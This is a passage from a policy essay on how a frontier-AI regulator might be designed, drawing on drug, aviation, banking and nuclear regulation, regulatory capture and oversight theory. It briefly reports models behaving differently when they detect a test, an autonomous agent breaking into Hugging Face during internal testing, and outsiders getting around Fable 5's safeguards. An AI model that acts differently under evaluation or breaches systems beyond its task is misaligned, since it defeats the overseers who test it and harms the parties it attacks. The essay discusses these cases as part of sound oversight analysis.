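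Reputation has drawbacks as a source of independence. The FDA's reputation suffers more when a drug it approved kills people than when people die waiting for an approval, so a regulator protecting its reputation has a reason to be too slow. A determined government can also ignore an agency's reputation. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services forced out Peter Marks, the FDA's chief vaccine regulator.

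A new AI agency would start without such a reputation and could earn one only by publishing judgements that turned out to be right. CAISI has stopped publishing its findings, so it cannot now do this.

### An FDA for AI?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier models. A drug is one chemical at a stated dose, but it isn't obvious whether an AI regulator should approve a model, a product built on it, or both. Drug reviewers know roughly what kinds of harm to look for, while nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a model's user can harm people who never chose to use it. They thought lighter forms of regulation and better testing might remove some of these obstacles over time.

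*Certified Safe* bases its design mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer planning to use more than a certain amount of computing power would need permission before training, and would have to describe the model, forecast its abilities and show that its security was good enough. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. The regulator would then check the results and issue a "deployment card" setting out how the developer could release the model and what safeguards it had to maintain.

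The proposal cites the FAA's safety record, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That record has since worsened, as a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed abroad, killing 346 people. Still, aircraft certification is an encouraging example because engineers write requirements for machines too complicated for any one person to understand.

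#### No agreed endpoint

*Certified Safe* identifies writing the list of requirements and designing a reliable experiment for each as two of the main obstacles. A cancer trial can count survivors, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe enough. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep models secure, and having the regulator judge whether each company's methods are adequate. They expect detailed rules to follow as knowledge improves. This approach requires less foresight from officials but more skilled staff, and they also call for building that capacity urgently.

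Testing AI has one advantage over testing drugs, which is that a trial costs very little. Suppose a failure happens with probability $r$ in each trial, and testers see none in $n$ trials. They can be 95% confident that $r$ is below the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A drug trial of 3,000 patients without a single case of liver failure shows only that the drug causes it in fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. No drug company could afford a trial of three million patients, but testers could run an AI model through three million tasks and lower the limit to 1 failure in a million. Even then, the model might fail 1,000 times in a billion real tasks.

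The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A liver's response to a drug doesn't depend on whether the patient is in a trial, but a model's behavior may depend on whether it is being tested. Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, showed that models may behave differently when they detect a test, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If a model does this, three million clean results would show little about its behavior in use.

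#### Harm before release

Thalidomide samples harmed people before the FDA had decided whether to approve the drug, and AI models can also do harm before a regulator reaches a decision. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier.

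Congress has not fully taken this point into account. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. The scheme proposed in *Certified Safe* would do better because it would require permission before training. But the paper lists a company's secret internal use of an unapproved model among the scheme's main difficulties, and the regulator would need people or monitoring inside the company to detect such use.

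#### Models that change after approval

A pill stays the same after approval, and a manufacturer that changes how it makes the pill may need the FDA's permission first. AI models keep changing after release because developers and their customers retrain them and connect them to new tools. Outsiders also find ways around the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did within two days of Fable 5's release. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes duties that continue after release. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report after a "substantial modification" and leave an official to decide what that means.

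That official could also raise the computing threshold that brings a model under the act, but not lower it. If companies learned to build dangerous models with computing power below the threshold, the act would not cover them until Congress changed it.

### Staff, pay and speed

The FDA has a budget of about $7 billion a year and had more than 18,000 staff before the government cut thousands of jobs in 2025. It charges over $4 million to review one application for a new drug with clinical data. CAISI's budget of about $10 million would cover the fees for roughly two such reviews.

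The UK AI Security Institute is much stronger, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, while the ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. Both are far below the $1 million that Mark Thomas thought an AI regulator would need to offer good engineers, although some have accepted much less at the British institute for interesting work and early access to models.

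In June, a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act gives the work to a different office, the Under Secretary for AI Security, which it creates in a single line of its definitions. The act authorises no money for the office and does not let it pay experts more than the usual scale, while the earlier draft would have given CAISI both funding and the power to pay more. The office has only a narrow power to charge fees.

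This small office would have 180 days to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, write the rules for licensing private evaluators and set up confidential channels for reporting incidents. In a 2009 review of 16 federal rules, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that they took about four years on average from start to finish. An office without staff would struggle to meet the 180-day deadline.

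The bill may change. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, published an outline of a new version on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Both changes would add to the office's work.

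AI companies, meanwhile, release new models every few months.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Average human trials of a successful drug | 9.2 years |
| FDA target for reviewing a standard new drug | 10 months |
| FRONTIER Act, writing the main rules | 180 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, writing its rules | 90 days |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 to its successor, Fable 5.1 | 12 weeks |
| American AI Security Act, government review of a model | 30 days, with 30 more possible |
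| June 2026 executive order, voluntary government access | Up to 30 days |

The FDA has 30 days to decide whether a company may start testing a drug on people, and the executive order gives the government the same time to examine a finished AI model. A longer review would hurt an AI company more than a drug company. A patent typically gives a successful drug about 13 years on the market without copies, and a ten-month review equals about 6% of that. A model that a successor replaces after 12 weeks would lose more than a third of that time to a 30-day review. Companies would push hard against longer reviews, and a government worried about China would be inclined to listen.

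An agency could save time by starting earlier. FDA staff know a drug well by the time the application arrives because they have followed its trials for years, and AI regulators could similarly follow a model during training. Some testers already work outside the release schedule. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined several companies' most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

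### Evaluators who work inside the company

Bank supervisors faced the problem of speed long before AI, because a bank can take on dangerous risks within days and an annual inspection would find them too late. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, therefore stations examiners inside the largest ones year-round. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath.

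Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team had six people, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

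Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly object if it thinks a cut goes too far. The six evaluators also don't share their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

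OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. On 16 November the company named four groups of assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, but its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), gives no starting date. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The fourth group, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares to contract work.

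The terms give OpenAI control over whom Apollo can talk to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information just because it looks bad.

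OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. That is a reasonable reply for a pilot, but the company had already dismissed three safety employees, who then said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

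That investigation also gives an idea of how much work outsiders can handle. Three researchers had six days on site in total, and there was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. The researchers admitted that the agents had much worse judgement than people. An understaffed agency would be tempted to use AI agents too, and would then be relying on the kind of system it was supposed to check.

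Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, though he sells security services and so has an interest in more auditing. But a large staff doesn't guarantee success. The Comptroller had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's traders lost more than $6 billion on a position the examiners had failed to spot, partly because the bank had kept information from them. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had found many of the problems, but the Federal Reserve had not forced the bank to fix them. When it collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

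## Whom does a regulator come to serve? The record of nuclear regulation

An examiner who spends years inside one bank hears its managers' explanations every day and may come to find them reasonable. Regulatory capture can happen this way without anyone taking a bribe. Nuclear power is a good field for studying capture because critics have accused American nuclear regulators both of serving the industry and of overregulating it, and because Japan rebuilt its regulator after the Fukushima disaster, which investigators blamed partly on capture.

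### How an industry wins over its regulator

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate it with his article.

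Stigler's explanation starts with who has a reason to act. Suppose a rule moves $500 million a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses $5, too little to be worth writing to Congress about, while each company gains $100 million and can afford many lobbyists. Small groups also find it easier to organise, a point that ProMarket (2021) says Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson. The companies can then reward politicians with campaign money and later with jobs.

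Stigler expected established companies to want strict rules, such as licences, that keep out new competitors. Companies can also gain from rules that are too weak. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, calls this corrosive capture. In frontier AI, a lax limit could save a few developers billions of dollars while adding a small risk for everyone else.

Regulators may also go easy on companies that could hire them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later employed them. But an official can impress future employers by being tough. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who left to join firms that defend clients against the SEC had, if anything, pursued their cases more aggressively.

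Even officials who want no favours need facts, and the industry has most of them. A company can hold back awkward results or overwhelm a small agency with technical detail. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies seemed to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not others.

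In a 2013 study of financial regulation, the law professor James Kwak described a subtler influence, cultural capture. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they know socially, see as part of their own group or regard as higher in status. A regulator influenced in this way believes she is serving the public, so a ban on gifts or a rule about future jobs would not help.

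### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too easily. A common piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to lean towards the railroads' view as it aged. The letter is evidence only of what one interested lawyer expected. Showing that a company gained from a rule doesn't establish capture either, since nearly every rule makes someone richer.

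Carpenter and Moss require three things of anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken, and must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser must also offer evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

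The public interest is the hardest of these to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one possible measure is the laws that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. Because the standard requires proof of intent, it will also miss some real cases, as Carpenter and Moss admit. Cultural capture would be especially hard to prove, because an official who has absorbed an industry's outlook may favor it without being pressured.

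They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing the agency, from weak capture, where the industry makes regulation worse but the public still gains from having it. Stigler's followers often recommended deregulation whenever they found any capture. For a weakly captured nuclear regulator, that would mean removing inspectors for being too friendly to the industry, even though the public still benefits from their inspections.

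### The agency that promoted reactors

In 1954, Congress directed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to protect the public from those plants. Its five commissioners had fixed terms, and the President could remove them only for stated faults.

In 1956 a group led by Detroit's electric company applied to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from the city. The AEC's advisory committee of reactor experts warned that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC approved construction and refused to publish the warning. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring its reports to be made public. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though almost no radiation escaped.

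The AEC continued to withhold bad news. In the mid-1960s its scientists estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, but the agency did not release the study until 1973. By then some of its own experts were testifying that its standards for emergency cooling were too weak. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and responsibility for research and promotion to another body.

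The industry probably did not capture the AEC in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Congress had ordered the agency to promote reactors, so it was following the law when it did. Many utilities in the 1950s were less enthusiastic than the AEC, which offered them research money and waived charges for fuel to persuade them to build. The AEC seems to have hidden the safety warnings largely to protect its own programme, since its success depended on reactors being built.

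### What the Fukushima inquiry found

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was a division of the economy ministry, which also promoted industry and growth, according to the International Business Times.

Japan's parliament appointed ten people from outside the government, including a seismologist, a chemist, lawyers and a local resident, to investigate the Fukushima accident. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they held 900 hours of hearings and described the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, as "regulatory capture". They called the accident "man-made" because the regulators and TEPCO's management had "deliberately postponed" decisions about safety measures (Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear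 Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012)).

The details support the charge. TEPCO had known since 2006 that a flood could cut off all power at the plant, but NISA never ordered it to prepare for severe flooding, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*. Regulators told operators that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power. The investigators found that the regulators then asked the operators to write the justification. Scientific American reported that regulators also left it to the companies to strengthen plants to meet new earthquake guidelines.

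The evidence on NISA comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard than the AEC's record does, since investigators could compel NISA to hand over documents and found the industry pressing for weaker rules. But it is hard to say how much of NISA's laxity TEPCO caused, because the government wanted more nuclear power and NISA's staff worked for the ministry responsible for that policy.

The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. The Onagawa plant is a good reason to doubt that explanation. It stood closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but its owner, a different Japanese company under the same regulators, had built it on much higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. NISA's weakness left each plant's safety to its owner's judgement.

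In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints the members with parliament's consent for five-year terms and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. The law also restricted staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, with exceptions in the early years. Every existing reactor had to meet new standards before it could restart.

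Japan's elected governments have found ways to influence its Nuclear Regulation Authority. In 2014 the government did not reappoint Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whose strictness had annoyed the utilities, and instead appointed a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry. In 2023 the authority voted four to one to accept a government plan to let reactors run for more than 60 years. But in November 2024 it rejected a restart for the first time, because an active fault might lie beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

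### Did the NRC stop nuclear power?

American critics of the NRC make the opposite complaint. The NRC opened in 1975, but the first U.S. reactor whose owner initially applied to build it after that, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, did not start running until 2023. It took nearly four years to license. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work getting the NRC to certify a design.

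The incentives also favour delay. The public will blame the NRC for a meltdown, but hardly anybody blames it for deaths from a coal plant's air pollution when the plant kept running because nobody built a reactor. Similarly, FDA officials tend to get more blame for harm from drugs they approve than for harm from drugs they delay.

Utilities also had their own reasons to stop building reactors. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive. Many of those orders predate the NRC. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in American construction costs from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of the building that encloses the reactor more than doubled between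 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

The NRC added years and hundreds of millions of dollars to recent projects, which matters a great deal to a small company, but faster licensing alone would not have made these plants cheap. Vogtle's two new reactors took about a decade to build after they were licensed and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. NuScale got its certification in January 2023 and lost its first customers that November, after the expected price of its electricity had risen by about half.

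The NRC has sometimes been too lenient as well. In late 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until mid-February at the owner's request. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a liner less than half an inch thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money. The owner later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information. Carpenter and Moss reserve the word "capture" for consistent or repeated bias, so one such decision would not qualify, but it shows how an insulated regulator can give way to a company that controls the information the regulator relies on.

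### The NRC under presidential pressure

Congress tried to speed up the NRC with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2. The law required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and gave it new powers to hire and pay experts.

President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and set a limit of 18 months for decisions on new reactors. Three weeks later he dismissed Commissioner Hanson. In July, E&E News, citing unnamed sources, reported that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency had told NRC officials to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested.

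The NRC has since changed quickly. A rule finalised in October 2026 lets applicants reuse evidence from those two departments, though the NRC promises to keep doing independent reviews (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*). In November it adopted schedules meant to finish contested hearings within the order's deadlines (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*). The same month it moved to narrow the work of the advisory committee that had warned the AEC about the Detroit reactor. The committee would stop routinely reviewing licence renewals and could no longer require the NRC to answer a proposed rule within 90 days. The change is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*).

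The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The NRC's budget request for 2027 was about 8% lower than its 2026 budget, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026).

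Supporters can point to results. Freedom Bunker's opinion piece *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) notes that the NRC approved construction of a small reactor in September after 14 months, instead of the 36 it had once estimated. It adds that most of the people the auditors interviewed did not worry about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. Those are gains if the reviews were sound, but a bad review might not cause an accident for decades.

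The changes are hard to classify as capture by industry, because a president can press for what an industry wants without the industry having captured anyone. Maize, in *NRC future*, argues that the executive order repeats the industry's long-standing complaints, and reactor start-ups supported the October rule. But Congress had already voted by a huge majority for faster licensing, and the President had his own reasons for wanting reactors, including electricity for AI data centres.

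All five NRC commissioners told a House hearing in 2026 that the agency's independence was critical (American Nuclear Society, *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has said that "independence does not mean isolation" and that rising demand for power requires faster decisions (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

### Insulation from whom?

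| Regulator | Could elected officials dismiss its heads freely? | Did it or its ministry promote nuclear power? | Notable conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, to 1974 | No | Yes | Withheld safety warnings |
| NISA, to 2012 | Yes | Yes | Left flood defences to operators |
| NRC, 1975 to May 2025 | No, by law | No | Slow licensing, but leniency at Davis-Besse |
| NRC, since June 2025 | Yes, in practice | No, but under orders to speed up licensing | Faster licensing with fewer staff |
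| Japan's authority, since 2012 | No | No | Refused a restart in 2024 |

Protection from dismissal did not stop the AEC from putting reactors before safety. The two regulators with the clearest record of playing down danger both belonged to organisations that were supposed to help the industry grow. This suggests that separating promotion from safety does more to keep a regulator honest than protecting its members' jobs, although five cases can't prove it. Japan changed both at once, so its experience can't show which one mattered.

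The NRC's legal protection against presidents lasted until one was willing to ignore it, and *Slaughter* now makes it hard to restore. The protection probably helped while presidents respected it, because an official who expects to keep her job can refuse a request. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Crowell said that the administration could fire him any day for reasons he would not know.

### How much influence AI companies have

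The most detailed study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They deliberately approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

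| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as framing regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| The social or technical status of company leaders | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

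Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or no rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One doubted that licences would add much of a barrier when training a model already cost a billion dollars. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews recorded opinions about influence, not its measured effects. They also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, which is probably why the experts said less about enforcement than about the content of the rules.

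Spending has grown a lot since then. OpenAI disclosed to Congress that it spent about $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million in 2025, far less than Meta's $26 million. Election spending is larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political group called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation.

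The money is evidence of intent and action, but the third part of the standard, that the money changed policy, is harder to establish. Several large technology companies wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it. Companies that disagree also cancel out some of each other's influence, a possibility Stigler's simple version leaves out.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, warns that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could also push a central AI regulator to protect them from competition with AI. They would have less reason to lobby an agency limited to catastrophic risks than one with power over every use of AI.

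People move in both directions between the companies and the testing bodies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. At the UK AI Security Institute, the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance work. These moves do not show favouritism, and the institutes could hardly have built strong laboratories without hiring from the few places where people learn to test frontier models. But this hiring makes a shared outlook more likely.

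Some evaluators also depend on the companies they judge. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. It became widely known only then that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them. Epoch apologised for not being more open and said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs their permission to examine their internal models.

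### Which safeguards have worked

The nuclear record most strongly supports separating safety from promotion. American AI policy combines them in the Commerce Department, which runs a programme to promote exports of American AI, houses the testing body CAISI and, under the FRONTIER Act, would gain the power to halt models. Moving CAISI to a department with no duty to promote AI would not require the Supreme Court's approval, since the President could still dismiss its head.

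Good evidence also supports changing who pays inspectors and how long they stay with the same plant. In Gujarat, auditors told the truth more often when the plants no longer chose and paid them, though the researchers changed other things too. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions in factories around the world. Inspectors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before and when the factory paid for the inspection. The study was not an experiment, and some of the drop on repeat visits may have come from factories improving.

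Rotating inspectors has a drawback, because newcomers take time to understand a complicated plant. The NRC stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant and has generally moved them on after seven years. AI evaluators embedded in a company would probably need to rotate sooner, since a team of six gets to know the company's staff quickly. But a company that trains new models every few months is also hard for newcomers to follow.

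Nuclear regulation has a long record of publishing expert dissent. After 1957 the NRC's predecessor could no longer hide its advisory committee's doubts. An AI regulator could have a similar committee, with a legal right to publish its doubts before a model is released. Congress would need to specify the committee's duties in the statute, because the NRC is now removing most of its own committee's tasks that the law does not require.

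The case for limits on later employment is weaker. They might stop an official from favouring a future employer, but the SEC study suggests that some officials do the opposite, and strict limits would put off the specialists the institutes most need. Disclosing meetings with lobbyists takes little effort, but most experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would restrain the industry.

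They put more weight on building expertise inside government, so that officials rely less on what companies tell them. But an agency may not use the powers it has. In the two years after the ADVANCE Act, the NRC used its new authority to give 18 employees a total of $335,000 in bonuses. By July 2026 it had not used its special powers to hire people directly or pay them more, even though it had lost about a sixth of its staff.

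## Who can check and overrule the agency?

Congress gave the NRC special powers to hire and pay experts, and senators can call in the commissioners to ask why they hardly used those powers. The senators can't hire the experts themselves, and to make the commission do it they would have to change its law or its budget. Insulating an agency removes much of elected officials' control over what it does next, so defenders of independent agencies rely heavily on accountability, which means questioning officials about what they have done.

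Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing documents is not enough, because nobody in particular has to read or judge them. Control is broader, since a minister can control a civil servant by giving her an order, without either of them explaining anything. Accountability can still influence decisions in advance, because officials often adjust their plans to avoid awkward questions.

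An AI agency would answer to several forums at once. Bovens lists legislatures and voters, courts, auditors, professional peers, and interest groups, and each applies its own standard. A court would ask whether a halt order was lawful, and a computer scientist would ask whether the test behind it was sound. Forums also struggle to find the person responsible when many people contributed to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Amazon, several other companies, and officials in different parts of the government all contributed to the June 2026 directive, so a committee trying to learn who had misjudged the danger would have had to question all of them.

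### Before a decision: aims, appointments and procedure

Legislators' influence over an agency is greatest before it decides anything, because they write its aims, set the rules for choosing its leaders and prescribe its procedures. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that much of this influence comes from the procedures. An agency that must announce a proposal and collect comments can't surprise Congress with a finished decision, and people who dislike the proposal have time to warn their representatives. Procedures can also favour one side, most simply by making the other side prove its case.

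American law on asbestos shows how much the burden of proof matters. The Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical already on sale was dangerous. It spent ten years and compiled 45,000 pages of evidence before it banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that a milder rule would be inadequate. By contrast, a company with a new drug has to prove that it is safe and effective, so an unclear result keeps the drug off the market. Tests of frontier models often give unclear results, so whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose.

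These controls are weakest in a security emergency. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) notes that the Administrative Procedure Act, the basic law on how American agencies make decisions, has exceptions for military authority and foreign affairs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was probably an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

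### During its work: patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways for legislators to watch an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to sue, and wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which take less of their time and let them claim credit for helping the people who complained. They were replying to scholars who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight.

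Many people raised concerns in June 2026. Six days after the letter to Anthropic, a bipartisan group in the House demanded that Lutnick justify the letter's legal and technical basis, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In July, the department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, answered questions about the order at a budget hearing, according to S&P Global. The hearing met all of Bovens's conditions because members could question him and then oppose his budget, but the department had already lifted the controls.

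Whether legislators learn anything from alarms depends on the system they set up. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, argue that delegating does not always amount to abdicating, but that oversight does not always prevent abdication either. One factor is how hard it is to raise the alarm. If complaining took no money or effort, every developer would complain about every halt and legislators would learn little. A lawsuit takes money and time, so filing one is better evidence that a company thinks it has a case.

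### How far an agency can drift

Agency drift is the gap between what an agency does and what those who delegated power to it want. Legislators may notice the gap and still be unable to close it. Suppose policy runs from 0, meaning no limits on frontier models, to 10, meaning a ban on new ones. The House wants 3, the Senate wants 5 and the President wants 8, and all three prefer the closest policy to their own. Congress passes a law intended to produce 5. The agency's staff prefer 6, so they read the law loosely and deliver 6.

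Both houses would like to go back to 5, but the President prefers 6 to 5 and vetoes their bill. The House or the President would block a change to any policy between 3 and 8, because tightening it would move it further from what the House wants and loosening it would move it further from what the President wants. The agency can choose anything in that range. If it went above 8, both houses and the President would agree on a law to bring the policy back.

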